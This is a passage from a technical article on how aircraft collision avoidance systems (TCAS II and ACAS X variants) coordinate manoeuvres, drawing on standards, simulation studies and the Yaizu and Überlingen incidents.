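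It also lets systems with different internal logic work together, because neither needs information about how the other reached its decision. TCAS II responds to a complement message by considering only RAs of the permitted sense. ACAS X adds a large penalty to every forbidden manoeuvre, then selects the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty.

### More than two aircraft

Less than 1% of resolution advisories occur in encounters with several threats. In these encounters, TCAS II and ACAS Xa exchange messages between pairs of aircraft, so an aircraft threatened by two equipped aircraft exchanges separate messages with each.

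The third aircraft's computer must still find a single manoeuvre that suits both threats. The aircraft may be able to pass above both or below both. If one is above and the other below, it may have to pass between them. TCAS II can then combine restrictions, for example by telling the crew not to climb or descend. This may leave less than the usual gap from one or both of the other aircraft.

Katz and colleagues explain how the two generations choose that manoeuvre. TCAS II first finds the best RA against each intruder alone. If these RAs all have the same sense, it issues the strongest, and if they conflict, it applies further rules. ACAS X scores each manoeuvre against each intruder, with higher scores being worse, and picks the manoeuvre whose worst score is lowest. Suppose one intruder is above and another is below. Climbing scores 9 against the upper aircraft and 1 against the lower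 one, descending scores 1 and 9, and staying level scores 4 against each. ACAS X picks staying level, because its worst score is 4 and the other two have a worst score of 9.

Agreement within each pair of aircraft does not guarantee that the whole group can comply. If A has agreed to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, every pair has opposite senses, but no arrangement of heights satisfies all three agreements. Such a circle would arise a quarter of the time if each pair settled its order by an independent coin toss. Real systems make it much less likely because they choose according to measured heights, and they can reverse an RA that is failing. Even so, a rule that works for two agents needs separate testing with three.

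### Intruders that cannot coordinate

When the other aircraft reports its height but has no collision avoidance system, TCAS II and ACAS Xa choose an RA from the geometry of the encounter alone. The other pilot may see the danger and manoeuvre in the same direction, and the systems cannot send a message to prevent this. They can only keep reassessing the encounter and strengthen or reverse the RA if necessary. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the collision risk about eightfold when only one aircraft has it, compared with 62-fold when both have it and follow their RAs.

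An equipped aircraft can temporarily become an intruder of this kind. Warnings about terrain or wind shear have priority over collision avoidance, so they switch the system to traffic warnings only. It stays in that mode until 10 seconds after the terrain or wind shear warning ends.

If an intruder does not report its height, TCAS II treats the intruder as being at the same height as its own aircraft, but gives only a traffic warning, and only below about 15,500 ft. Military pilots use this limitation when openly escorting an airliner. A fighter pilot can switch off height reporting so that the airliner's crew may get a warning but not an instruction to climb or descend.

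Some aircraft have no transponder but broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B. TCAS II does not track them. ACAS Xa can optionally issue a traffic warning about them, but not an RA, because the two aircraft cannot exchange coordination messages.

ACAS Xu can also use an onboard radar, so it can issue RAs even against an aircraft that transmits nothing. An unmanned aircraft needs this ability more than an airliner does, because it has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft.

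### Making room for unlike systems

ACAS Xa had to work in airspace full of TCAS II aircraft, so it sends them a setting that it does not need for its own decisions. This setting, called the sensitivity level, affects how early TCAS II alerts. When two TCAS II aircraft exchange levels, both use the higher one. While ACAS Xa can issue RAs, it sends level 3 to every TCAS II aircraft. This is the lowest level at which TCAS II issues RAs, so the message never raises the other aircraft's setting.

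TCAS II and ACAS Xa treat each other as peers. Both are designed for aircraft that can climb at 2,500 ft per minute and exchange messages addressed to a specific aircraft on the transponder frequencies. Future aircraft may lack one of these abilities. According to EUROCONTROL, ACAS Xa therefore allows systems to exchange information about their capabilities. A new system can announce which coordination methods it supports and that other aircraft should not treat it as a peer.

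The common rules are in EUROCAE's interoperability standard, ED-264, and its American counterpart, DO-382, from the standards organisation RTCA. According to EUROCAE's standard for ACAS Xu, their purpose is to ensure that a new collision avoidance function does not degrade the performance of existing systems. ED-264 has 68 pages, while the ACAS Xu standard, which includes the full algorithms, has 1,810. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less two systems need to share to coordinate than to be identical.

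ED-264 uses the terms senior, junior and peer for the relative status of two systems, and it prohibits some combinations of equipment:

- A junior system must always be able to offer something other than a vertical manoeuvre, such as a turn. The likely reason is that it has to fit around a senior system's vertical choice.
- A junior system must have a transponder that can announce its status. Otherwise the rules for coordination break down.
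- A senior system that queries other transponders must be able to calculate vertical manoeuvres, even if it would rather turn.
- An aircraft must not coordinate with an address made up entirely of zeros or entirely of ones.

A senior system must calculate vertical manoeuvres because of the reversal rule. When a TCAS II aircraft has the higher address, it waits for its partner to start any geometric reversal. If the partner could calculate only turns, it would never start a reversal, and the TCAS II aircraft could be left with a bad RA. So a new system can disable a safety feature in an old one without sending a wrong message, if it takes the priority role but does not do everything that role requires.

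When a new system has an old transponder, other aircraft cannot distinguish the system from TCAS II, and EUROCAE expects the coordination to be inappropriate or incorrect in some circumstances. The standard still permits some of these installations.

ED-264 also prepares for passive systems, which would track other aircraft without sending them queries. These systems would rely largely on ADS-B for tracking, and the standard assumes they would also coordinate through it, using broadcasts that contain the same complements as today's messages. In 2020, EUROCAE treated passive systems as a future concept, and even that year's new transponders did not provide for the broadcasts. The designers included the provisions early because aircraft stay in service for a long time, and future systems will be limited if the present generation cannot send the new messages.

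In the standard's example of a case where coordination is impossible, a passive system that needs the broadcasts meets an ACAS Xu aircraft that cannot send them. The passive system must then issue no RA, and the ACAS Xu aircraft provides all the protection. This is a kind of fallback because it avoids contradictory instructions, but it works only if the ACAS Xu aircraft can resolve the danger alone.

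Some drones remain outside these arrangements. ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones, does not coordinate with TCAS II or ACAS Xa, which cannot detect the drones that use it, so the drone alone has to avoid the larger aircraft. Coordination with other small drones would need a radio link that, according to EUROCONTROL, was not yet available in April 2025. Some manufacturers sell drones with proprietary algorithms, whose manoeuvres might not be compatible with those of TCAS II and ACAS X.

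### Why turns are harder to coordinate

ACAS Xu is the first operational collision avoidance system to issue instructions to turn. Many uncrewed aircraft cannot climb as well as an airliner, so ACAS Xu normally specifies a vertical speed of 1,000 ft per minute instead of 1,500 and can add a turn to make up the difference. It can instruct the remote pilot to turn left and climb at the same time, or the aircraft can follow the instructions automatically.

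ACAS Xu's complement messages have separate vertical and horizontal parts. When an ACAS Xu aircraft meets an airliner with TCAS II, they coordinate only the vertical part. When two ACAS Xu aircraft meet, they can coordinate both, and each part can reverse independently. ACAS Xu follows the same basic rule of respecting a complement that has already arrived, with one exception. If the aircraft with the higher address has selected a manoeuvre that crosses the other aircraft's height, the other aircraft, which has priority, has 3 seconds to make it switch to one that does not.

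ACAS Xu also gives earlier, non-binding guidance to help the pilot stay well clear of other traffic. This guidance must be compatible with any RA in the other aircraft. ED-264 requires systems that provide it to monitor the other aircraft's transmissions, but the guidance involves no complement messages of its own. The standard does not cover whether the guidance functions of two different designs are compatible.

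Up and down mean the same thing to both aircraft, but left and right depend on which way each is facing. Suppose two aircraft are 4 nautical miles apart on a collision course, and each instantly turns 30 degrees and then flies straight. The table gives their distance at closest approach.

| Encounter | Both turn right | One turns right and the other left |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 2.0 miles | Collision |
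| One overtaking the other from directly behind, at 500 and 400 knots | 2.0 miles | 3.9 miles |
| Crossing at right angles, at equal speeds | 2.0 miles | Collision |
| Crossing at right angles, one twice as fast | 2.0 miles | 2.2 miles if each turns away from the other, 0.9 miles if each turns towards it |

In the crossing at equal speeds, turning away from each other only postpones the collision. If one aircraft is twice as fast, turning away is slightly better than both turning right. The best choice can therefore change with speed alone, so a fixed rule such as "always turn opposite ways" would be dangerous.

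Real turns take time, and aircraft are seldom on an exact collision course, so the system has to handle more than these four cases. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X logic chooses a vertical manoeuvre using the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the previous RA and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It chooses a turn using the range, bearing, relative heading, both speeds, the previous RA and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

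Errors in measuring bearing add to the difficulty. A transponder reply includes the aircraft's height, but the receiver has to estimate the bearing from small differences in the signal, and the errors tend to persist from one measurement to the next. The systems on two aircraft might therefore classify the same encounter differently, one as overtaking and the other as crossing. If each then applied the right rule for its own classification, their turns could clash.

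### A lookup table for compatible turns

In ACAS Xu, one aircraft, the leader, interprets the geometry of the encounter for both. The leader first finds its own turn in the main logic table. It then uses a separate coordination table to decide whether to send "do not turn left" or "do not turn right" to the other aircraft, the follower. The follower only has to avoid the forbidden direction, so it does not need to work out whether the encounter is head-on or crossing.

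The designers compute the coordination table much like the main one, by dynamic programming. The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each earlier situation, it estimates the average penalty for each available choice, assuming that the system chooses well from then on. The choices are manoeuvres in the main table and messages the leader could send in the coordination table. The coordination table therefore records which prohibition is likely to lead to the best outcome, given the positions and speeds of both aircraft.

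*Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft Using Coordination Tables* proposes a shared table for drones whose collision avoidance systems differ. The method starts with an optimal joint solution, the best pair of manoeuvres for the two aircraft together. Each drone keeps its own logic but must move in the direction the joint solution assigns it. Manufacturers would have to agree on the table but could disagree about when to alert or how sharply to turn.

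The researchers tested the table with aircraft that followed various policies, and measured safety and efficiency. The table improved safety when the two aircraft had different systems, and the improvement was large in dangerous encounters. This is encouraging evidence that different kinds of agents can benefit from sharing only a small part of their decision procedure. But the result applies only to the policies tested, and a drone that responded late or ignored the prescribed direction could still spoil the other aircraft's manoeuvre.

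A shared table also works only if both aircraft read compatible entries. If each consulted its own copy, a small difference in their position estimates could put them on opposite sides of a boundary where the recommended pair of turns changes. Different editions of the table could cause the same problem. Both problems are less likely in ACAS Xu, because only the leader looks up the message and the follower must comply with it.

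## Simulated encounters between unlike systems

Because TCAS II will stay in service for years, the developers of ACAS X needed to know, before it entered service, how the two systems would interact. Most of the evidence comes from simulation. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology master's thesis *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar (2013) paired a development version of ACAS X first with itself and then with TCAS.

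Each two-aircraft test used about 1.33 million encounters between equipped aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of radar tracks. Every encounter appeared twice, with the two aircraft swapping flight paths, so that the lower transponder address was not associated with any particular kind of path. The simulated pilots responded as crews are meant to, except that they took 3 seconds instead of 2½ to react to any RA after the first. The sensors had typical errors of 50 ft in range and 10 degrees in bearing.

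The tests counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so a risk ratio of 0.05 means that 5% of the original risk remains. The remaining risk comes from unresolved NMACs, which would have happened without the system too, and induced NMACs, which happen only because of the system. Asmar notes that the aviation community regards induced NMACs as worse.

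### What coordination is worth

The designers computed the ACAS X table on the assumption that the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system and changes its vertical speed only at random. When two aircraft both used this table without coordination, the risk ratio was 0.0533, compared with 0.0150 when only one used it and the other was an unequipped aircraft with a modern transponder. Equipping both aircraft without coordination was far better than equipping neither, but apparently worse than equipping only one.

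The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of encounters, but the induced risk supports the same conclusion. It made up 59% of the risk that remained when the two aircraft did not coordinate. Each aircraft had a good policy for meeting an aircraft that takes no avoiding action, but in this test both took avoiding action.

Asmar calls the TCAS style of coordination "forced cooperation". In its basic form, only the aircraft without priority has to obey complement messages. This alone reduced the risk ratio about eightfold, to 0.0066. Asmar then added four refinements:

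- If the other aircraft issues an RA first, the priority aircraft's first RA must be compatible with it. The other crew has probably started to manoeuvre, and a reversal would waste that.
- The priority aircraft's computer adds a penalty to later RAs that clash with the other's message. This reduces reversals, but makes the system less robust if the other pilot is not actually following the RA.
- When a clash forces an aircraft to change direction, a large cost discourages the computer from cancelling the RA altogether. Otherwise the crew might hear that the danger was over and then receive an instruction in the opposite direction.
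- For a while after a message arrives, changing the RA costs more, which gives the other aircraft time to respond. An exception allows a reversal if the other aircraft is clearly manoeuvring the wrong way.

| Coordination between two ACAS X aircraft | Risk ratio | Induced part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0533 | 0.0313 |
| Basic forced cooperation | 0.0066 | 0.0046 |
| With the first three refinements | 0.0029 | 0.0020 |
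| With all four refinements | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |

Asmar also tried adding the other aircraft's chosen direction to the table, so that the optimisation would allow for the restrictions in advance. This made the table five times as large but lowered the risk ratio only from 0.00185 to 0.00183. Almost all the benefit came from a few rules applied on top of logic that the designers had optimised for encounters with an uncooperative aircraft.

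### Coordinating without exchanging advisories

If two aircraft carry the same table, each could in principle work out what the other will do and choose the opposite, which Asmar calls implicit coordination. Even two copies of ACAS X do not do this automatically, because the table treats its own aircraft's movement differently from the other's. Looking up the same encounter from each cockpit can therefore result in both aircraft being told to climb.

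In Asmar's solution, both aircraft solve the encounter from the priority aircraft's point of view. The priority aircraft looks up its best RA as usual. The other aircraft's computer swaps the two aircraft's heights and vertical speeds, looks up what the priority aircraft should do, and selects the mirror image, such as a descent instead of a climb. The aircraft exchange no advisories, but they need each other's addresses to determine which has priority.

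Every RA needs an exact opposite for this to work, so Asmar removed the RAs that tell a crew to maintain its present climb or descent. As a result, some of the figures below differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Method | Risk ratio with perfect sensing | Risk ratio with realistic sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0.0563 | 0.0548 |
| Implicit coordination | 0.0086 | 0.0348 |
| Forced cooperation, using messages | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
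| Implicit coordination and messages together | 0.0041 | 0.0065 |

Implicit coordination reduced the risk 6.5-fold with perfect sensing but only 1.6-fold with realistic sensing errors. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the shared rule is that the higher aircraft climbs. Aircraft A, which has priority, is at 10,010 ft, and aircraft B is at 10,005 ft. Each knows its own height, but transponders round the height they report to the nearest 25 ft, so each receives 10,000 ft for the other. A's computer calculates that A is 10 ft higher and selects a climb. B's computer calculates that A is 5 ft lower, predicts that A will descend, and also selects a climb.

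Both computers apply the same rule correctly, but to different estimates of the situation. A complement message avoids this problem because B no longer has to infer A's decision. Sensor errors raised the risk ratio by 29% when the aircraft used messages, compared with a fourfold increase under implicit coordination.

The risk ratio for the uncoordinated aircraft was about the same with and without sensing errors, because knowing exactly where another aircraft is does not reveal which way it is about to go.

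Implicit coordination with perfect sensing did worse than messages with noisy sensors, and using both did worse than using messages alone. Asmar suggests this is probably because the second aircraft uses an answer computed for the first aircraft's situation, which may not be the best for its own. The method also requires both aircraft to carry the same table, so it would not help when an aircraft with ACAS X meets one with TCAS.

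### Optimising for a cooperative partner

ACAS X assumes that the other aircraft will not cooperate, which seems wasteful when the other aircraft has the same system. Asmar therefore recomputed the table assuming that the other aircraft was using the original one. The next version assumed that the other aircraft was using the recomputed table, and so on for seven rounds. The approach draws on level-k thinking, a model of strategic behaviour in which people act on what they believe others will do.

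The new table lowered the risk ratio between equipped aircraft by 6.5%, from 0.00185 to 0.00173. But it raised the risk ratio against unequipped aircraft by 8% (from 0.0150 to 0.0162) when their transponders report height in 25 ft steps, and by 25% (from 0.0208 to 0.0260) when they report it in 100 ft steps.

The absolute changes make the trade look even worse. Suppose a proportion p of encounters involve an equipped partner and the rest involve an unequipped aircraft with the finer height reports, and that all are equally dangerous without a system. The new table reduces the average risk only if

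0.00012p > 0.0012(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 0.91, or about 0.98 if the unequipped aircraft have the coarser height reports. Real traffic seems to be well below that. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used 1,628 encounters from European radar recordings, and both aircraft were equipped in only half of them.

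### Partners that respond late or not at all

The Überlingen collision made designers especially concerned about equipped aircraft that do not follow their RAs. Asmar tested this case by changing one simulated pilot's response while the other responded normally.

| Pilot response | Two TCAS | Two ACAS X | Two ACAS X, optimised for a cooperative partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.0025 | 0.0019 | 0.0017 |
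| Priority pilot 2 seconds late | 0.0057 | 0.0049 | 0.0052 |
| Other pilot 2 seconds late | 0.0053 | 0.0047 | 0.0060 |
| Priority pilot never responds | 0.0576 | 0.0267 | 0.0296 |
| Other pilot never responds | 0.0398 | 0.0219 | 0.0242 |

A delay of 2 seconds at least doubled the risk in every case. When one pilot never responded, the risk rose 12- to 14-fold for ordinary ACAS X and 16- to 23-fold for TCAS. The risk was higher when the unresponsive pilot was in the priority aircraft, probably because the other aircraft then has less freedom to reverse.

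The ordinary version of ACAS X did better than TCAS in every row. The version optimised for a cooperative partner was the best of the three only when both pilots responded normally, and it did worse than TCAS when the pilot without priority was slow.

An equipped partner that never responds also looks more dangerous than an unequipped one, with a risk ratio of 0.0219 or 0.0267 compared with 0.0150. The encounter sets again differ, but the result is consistent with EUROCONTROL's warning about complement messages from aircraft whose crews disobey their own resolution advisories (RAs).

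### When TCAS meets ACAS X

Asmar next put TCAS in one aircraft and ACAS X in the other, using the full forced cooperation scheme. The unresolved column below is the total minus the induced part.

| Priority aircraft | Other aircraft | Risk ratio | Unresolved | Induced | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | TCAS | 0.00254 | 0.00200 | 0.00054 | 0.62% |
| ACAS X | TCAS | 0.00259 | 0.00107 | 0.00152 | 0.06% |
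| TCAS | ACAS X | 0.00209 | 0.00104 | 0.00105 | 0.20% |
| ACAS X | ACAS X | 0.00185 | 0.00084 | 0.00101 | 0.21% |

Asmar concludes that adding an ACAS X aircraft "either maintains or improves safety". One mixed pair had 18% less risk than two TCAS aircraft, and the other had 2% more. The thesis gives no margins of error for these figures, so the 2% increase may not be real. The conclusion is reasonable as a statement about total risk.

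Mixed pairs had about half as many unresolved NMACs as pairs of TCAS aircraft, but two to three times as many induced ones. They also had 50% more induced NMACs than pairs of ACAS X aircraft when ACAS X had priority, and slightly more when TCAS did. Some of the increase over TCAS pairs may therefore come from combining the two systems rather than from ACAS X itself. Asmar recommends more work on induced NMACs despite the good overall results.

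TCAS and ACAS X differ in when they alert as well as in what they advise. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS bases its decisions on a single estimate of each aircraft's position and movement, while ACAS X uses a weighted set of possibilities. In Asmar's mixed encounters, TCAS issued an RA 47% of the time and ACAS X only 17%. These figures and the overall alert rate imply that only the TCAS crew received an RA in about 65% of the mixed encounters with at least one RA. When both aircraft had TCAS, both crews received an RA in about 89% of the encounters with at least one.

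This mismatch may have an advantage. Mixed pairs had far fewer reversals than two TCAS aircraft, probably because one system usually alerted before the other. Two copies of one system are likely to alert at the same moment and need a tie-break. Consistent with this, nearly all the reversals between two TCAS aircraft were in the aircraft without priority.

### The European validation

EUROCONTROL tested a much later version, ACAS Xa, before its approval in Europe. Its analysts built an encounter model from over 12 million flight hours of radar data and compared ACAS Xa with version 7.1 of TCAS II. The safety tests used 9 million encounters and took about three months of cloud computing. The analysts looked for any measure on which ACAS Xa was worse, rather than trying to prove that it was better. The acceptance criteria they used as a guide give performance in mixed pairs at least as much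 weight as performance between two ACAS Xa aircraft.

Across all altitudes, mixed pairs did not differ significantly from pairs of TCAS aircraft when the aircraft facing ACAS Xa broadcast its position through ADS-B. Both types of pair had a risk ratio below 0.0025. But between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, encounters were significantly worse when one or both aircraft had ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL's summary gives a risk ratio in this band of 0.0036 for TCAS, 0.0040 for ACAS Xa against aircraft with ADS-B, and 0.0046 for ACAS Xa against aircraft without it.

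The analysts traced the difference to induced NMACs in vertical chases, where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. ACAS Xa sometimes told a crew to level off when doing so meant crossing the other aircraft's altitude. Between two equipped aircraft, this happened only when ACAS Xa had priority. ACAS X also had priority in the riskier of Asmar's mixed pairs, but the thesis does not identify the cause, and the software changed a great deal in the nine years between the studies. Both studies suggest that a mixed pair should be tested in each role separately.

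Another problem with RAs that cross the other aircraft's height is that some pilots are reluctant to follow them. The simulations predicted about 40% fewer crossing RAs between equipped aircraft once all of them have ACAS Xa, but EUROCONTROL expects a considerable period before then with more crossing RAs than today. Testing only an all-TCAS fleet and an all-ACAS Xa fleet would have missed this increase, because crossing RAs are most common when the fleet is mixed.

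EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa, largely because it reduces risk more than TCAS when a pilot does not follow a resolution advisory (RA). When both aircraft were equipped but one pilot did not follow the RA, the risk ratio was 0.021 with ACAS Xa and 0.039 with TCAS. This gain of 0.018 is about 18 times the largest loss in the problem altitude band. EUROCONTROL therefore calculates that, even in that band, ACAS Xa is better overall if more than about one pilot in 18 fails to follow an RA. It says operational studies suggest that the actual proportion is higher.

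### Three aircraft

Mixing systems had a clearer effect on induced risk when Asmar simulated three equipped aircraft. The total risk ratio was 0.0822 when all three had ACAS X and 0.0892 when all three had TCAS. All six mixed arrangements had total risk ratios between these values, but their induced risk did not fall between the levels for the two unmixed arrangements.

| Systems, in order of priority | Risk ratio | Induced part |
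|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, ACAS X, ACAS X | 0.0822 | 0.0017 |
| TCAS, ACAS X, ACAS X | 0.0844 | 0.0033 |
| ACAS X, ACAS X, TCAS | 0.0860 | 0.0052 |
| TCAS, ACAS X, TCAS | 0.0869 | 0.0044 |
| ACAS X, TCAS, TCAS | 0.0873 | 0.0050 |
| ACAS X, TCAS, ACAS X | 0.0874 | 0.0065 |
| TCAS, TCAS, ACAS X | 0.0884 | 0.0060 |
| TCAS, TCAS, TCAS | 0.0892 | 0.0037 |

Five of the six mixed arrangements had more induced risk than either uniform one. Changing the order of priority among the same three systems could also change the results considerably. With two ACAS X aircraft and one TCAS aircraft, the induced risk was twice as large when the TCAS aircraft was second in priority as when it was first.

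When the third aircraft was unequipped, many induced NMACs occurred because an RA issued against one equipped aircraft sent the other towards the unequipped one. The system often then told that crew to level off and pass between the other two aircraft, which would have worked if both had been able to move away. Asmar added a check that can prevent this instruction when an unequipped aircraft is too close in height, for example within 150 ft and not moving apart fast enough.

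Asmar also ran artificial stress tests in which up to ten aircraft converged on the same point within 40 seconds. ACAS X did much better than TCAS when there were more than three aircraft. But all the aircraft in each test used the same system, so these results don't extend to mixed traffic. EUROCONTROL ran no simulations with three or more aircraft because it had too few European recordings of such encounters to model them reliably.

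### An uncrewed aircraft that coordinates only its turns

A different mismatch arises when an uncrewed aircraft's system issues only turn advisories and leaves the aircraft free to climb or descend. A sudden vertical change can then make an RA from TCAS or ACAS Xa ineffective for a crewed aircraft. *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015) gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft climbing slowly near its maximum altitude. It may have to descend to turn, just as the crewed aircraft above it receives an RA to descend past it.

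Londner simulated several million encounters as a deliberate worst case. The uncrewed aircraft ignored the instruction to turn and, five seconds after first receiving it, changed its vertical speed by up to 1,500 ft per minute towards the crewed aircraft's intended path.

Londner compared the results with encounters against an ordinary unequipped aircraft, for which the risk ratio was 0.030 with TCAS and 0.014 with ACAS Xa. Vertical changes of up to 500 ft per minute generally kept the risk at or below these benchmarks, except with ACAS Xa when the uncrewed aircraft could climb or descend at up to 1,500 ft per minute. Larger changes could push the risk above the benchmark for either system.

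One-way coordination was enough to fix this. Whenever the crewed aircraft issued an RA, the uncrewed aircraft had to obey the matching "do not climb" or "do not descend", levelling off if necessary, but placed no restriction on the crewed aircraft. This brought the risk below the benchmark in every configuration. Following the instruction to turn, without vertical coordination, also did so in all but one configuration, in which TCAS faced the most extreme vertical manoeuvre.

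The benchmarks are easy to beat, however, because Londner capped the uncrewed aircraft's vertical speed at 500, 1,000 or 1,500 ft per minute, while the unequipped aircraft in the benchmark encounters had no special cap. An aircraft that climbs and descends slowly is easier to avoid, so a result below the benchmark does not prove that the sudden manoeuvre was harmless. The uncrewed aircraft also had perfect sensors.

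Timing also mattered. With the largest vertical change, the instruction to turn came on average 7 seconds before the TCAS alert across all encounters, but only 2.7 seconds before it in those that ended in an NMAC. For ACAS Xa, it came 4.3 seconds before the alert across all encounters and 1.3 seconds after it in the NMACs. A change well before the alert gives the other system time to account for it, and a change well after it may come too late to matter. The dangerous period lies in between, and it differed for the two systems. A rule about when an uncrewed aircraft may change its vertical speed could therefore be safe with one system and inadequate with another. Part of the ACAS Xa result came from an unwanted reversal behaviour that its developers expected to remove.

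### Searching for failures

Most randomly sampled encounters end safely, so random sampling is an inefficient way to find failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to search for them directly. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the uncertain parts of the simulation, such as sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in an NMAC, using the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next.

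The search accounts for probability because almost any system can fail in strange enough circumstances. A car can do little, for example, if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. The most likely sequence of events leading to a failure is usually more useful to a designer than the most spectacular one.

A variant of the method runs two simulators in parallel and searches for encounters in which a new system fails but an older one succeeds. Lee and colleagues used these methods to test ACAS X prototypes in encounters with two and three aircraft, compared the prototypes with TCAS, and reported the results to the development team. The same approach could search for encounters in which two TCAS aircraft avoid a collision but a mixed pair does not. It cannot prove that no failures remain. Formal verification can prove this for a mathematical model of the system, but analysts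 usually have to simplify the model or consider only part of the system.

### What encounter models and simulated pilots leave out

An encounter model reproduces the kinds of traffic in its data. EUROCONTROL's data came from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the previous European model did not adequately represent encounters like the one at Überlingen, and warns that a single unforeseen type of encounter, a "black swan", could change the assessment of a system.

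Even a very large sample doesn't remove this problem. In encounters between an equipped and an unequipped aircraft, EUROCONTROL's recorded radar tracks suggested that ACAS Xa would cause 39% more height deviations of over 300 ft than TCAS, while artificial encounters based on similar recordings suggested 31% fewer. Both results had a statistical confidence of at least 99%, but that figure reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited number of encounters, whether or not they are realistic. EUROCONTROL gave more weight to the radar tracks.

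EUROCONTROL considers its overall risk ratios accurate to about 0.001 and says that smaller differences cannot reasonably be distinguished. The risk ratios for Asmar's four pairings of TCAS and ACAS X are all within 0.00074 of one another. If Asmar's model has similar limits, its results can support the conclusion that all four pairings are very safe when pilots comply, but they cannot support a ranking. The evidence for large effects, such as the benefit of coordination or the harm from a pilot who never responds, is much stronger.

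Absolute risk estimates vary considerably between studies. Asmar's figure for two TCAS aircraft amounts to a 390-fold reduction in risk, while the earlier estimate that Katz and colleagues cite is 62-fold. Differences in encounters, versions and assumptions could contribute to the gap.

The simulated pilots are simpler than real ones. In the main tests, they all respond after the same delay and with the same acceleration. The tests of poor responses include pilots who are 2 seconds late and pilots who do nothing, but none who fly the opposite way because a controller has told them to. Asmar changed only one pilot's behaviour at a time, so the results don't cover encounters in which both crews respond badly.

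Simulations of the standard logic can also miss faults in the equipment that manufacturers build. EUROCONTROL mentions two recent bugs in how TCAS II units tracked other aircraft. They had escaped careful validation and took more than a year to find and correct. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa closely from its first use in Europe.

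## Accidents and near misses in which agreed manoeuvres failed

In simulations, the risk of collision rises steeply when one pilot ignores a resolution advisory (RA) and the other obeys. This happened to airliners over Japan in January 2001 and over southern Germany in July 2002. Both times, the collision avoidance systems had agreed on opposite manoeuvres, but the crew advised to climb followed a controller's instruction to descend.

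### The near miss over Yaizu, January 2001

A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people on board was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 ft. A DC-10 of the same airline, with 250 on board, was cruising across its path at 37,000 ft. A trainee controller was handling both flights under a supervisor. In its July 2002 report, Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed the last minute from radar, radio and onboard recordings.

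| Time | Controllers | Boeing 747 | DC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:54:15 | The radar display shows a conflict alert | Climbing through about 36,700 ft | Level at 37,000 ft |
| 15:54:18 to 15:54:19 | | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 15:54:27 | The trainee tells the 747 to descend to 35,000 ft | | |
| 15:54:34 to 15:54:35 | | RA to climb. The crew has just begun to reduce thrust and lower the nose | RA to descend |
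| 15:54:38 | The trainee tells the DC-10 to turn | | No reply |
| 15:54:43 | | Peaks at about 37,200 ft and starts down | Starts down |
| 15:54:49 | The trainee again tells the DC-10 to turn | Still descending, with an RA to climb | RA strengthens to a faster descent. No reply to the controller |
| 15:54:55 | The supervisor tells "flight 957" to descend, but no such flight is nearby | | |
| 15:55:02 | The supervisor tells the 747 to climb | No reply | |
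| 15:55:05 to 15:55:06 | | RA strengthens to a faster climb. The crew steepens the descent | The crew starts to pull up |
| 15:55:11 | | Passes below the DC-10 | Passes above the 747 |

The EUROCONTROL safety notice *Near collision over Yaizu* (ACAS II Bulletin, 2022) gives an estimated vertical gap of 130 ft between the aircraft, though the 747's captain thought it was about 10 metres (33 ft). The 747's sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously, and threw a drinks cart through the cabin ceiling.

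The commission found that the trainee had confused the two flights. If the trainee had told the DC-10's crew to descend, the instruction would have matched the advisories that came a few seconds later.

The 747's captain told the investigators that the aircraft was already descending when the climb advisory sounded, and that the controller could presumably see all the traffic. He also feared stalling if he raised the nose with the engines at idle. These reasons are understandable, but none of them concerned what the DC-10's crew had been told to do. According to the bulletin, the 747 would have reached 37,800 ft by the closest approach if it had followed its first advisory. The DC-10 would have been somewhere below 37,000 ft.

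Each crew could see the other aircraft, but this did little to help them. Both aircraft were descending for the last 20 seconds, and their heights stayed within about 200 ft of each other. According to the bulletin, the investigators believed that pilots at high speed and high altitude can hardly judge another aircraft's movement by eye until it is very close.

### The Überlingen collision, July 2002

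Seventeen months later, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north to Brussels with two people on board and a Tupolev 154 flying west to Barcelona with 69 were both at 36,000 ft near Lake Constance. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7.0, and the same controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), by the German federal accident investigators, gives this sequence of events.

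| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev 154 | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft | | |
| 21:34:56 | | RA to climb. The pilot is pushing the nose down | RA to descend |
| 21:34:58 to 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out the climb advisory. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts down |
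| 21:35:02 | | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction and reports traffic on the Tupolev's right | The instructor acknowledges. The copilot sees the traffic on the left | |
| 21:35:05 | | The pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 21:35:10 | | | RA strengthens to a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
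| 21:35:24 | | RA strengthens to a faster climb | |
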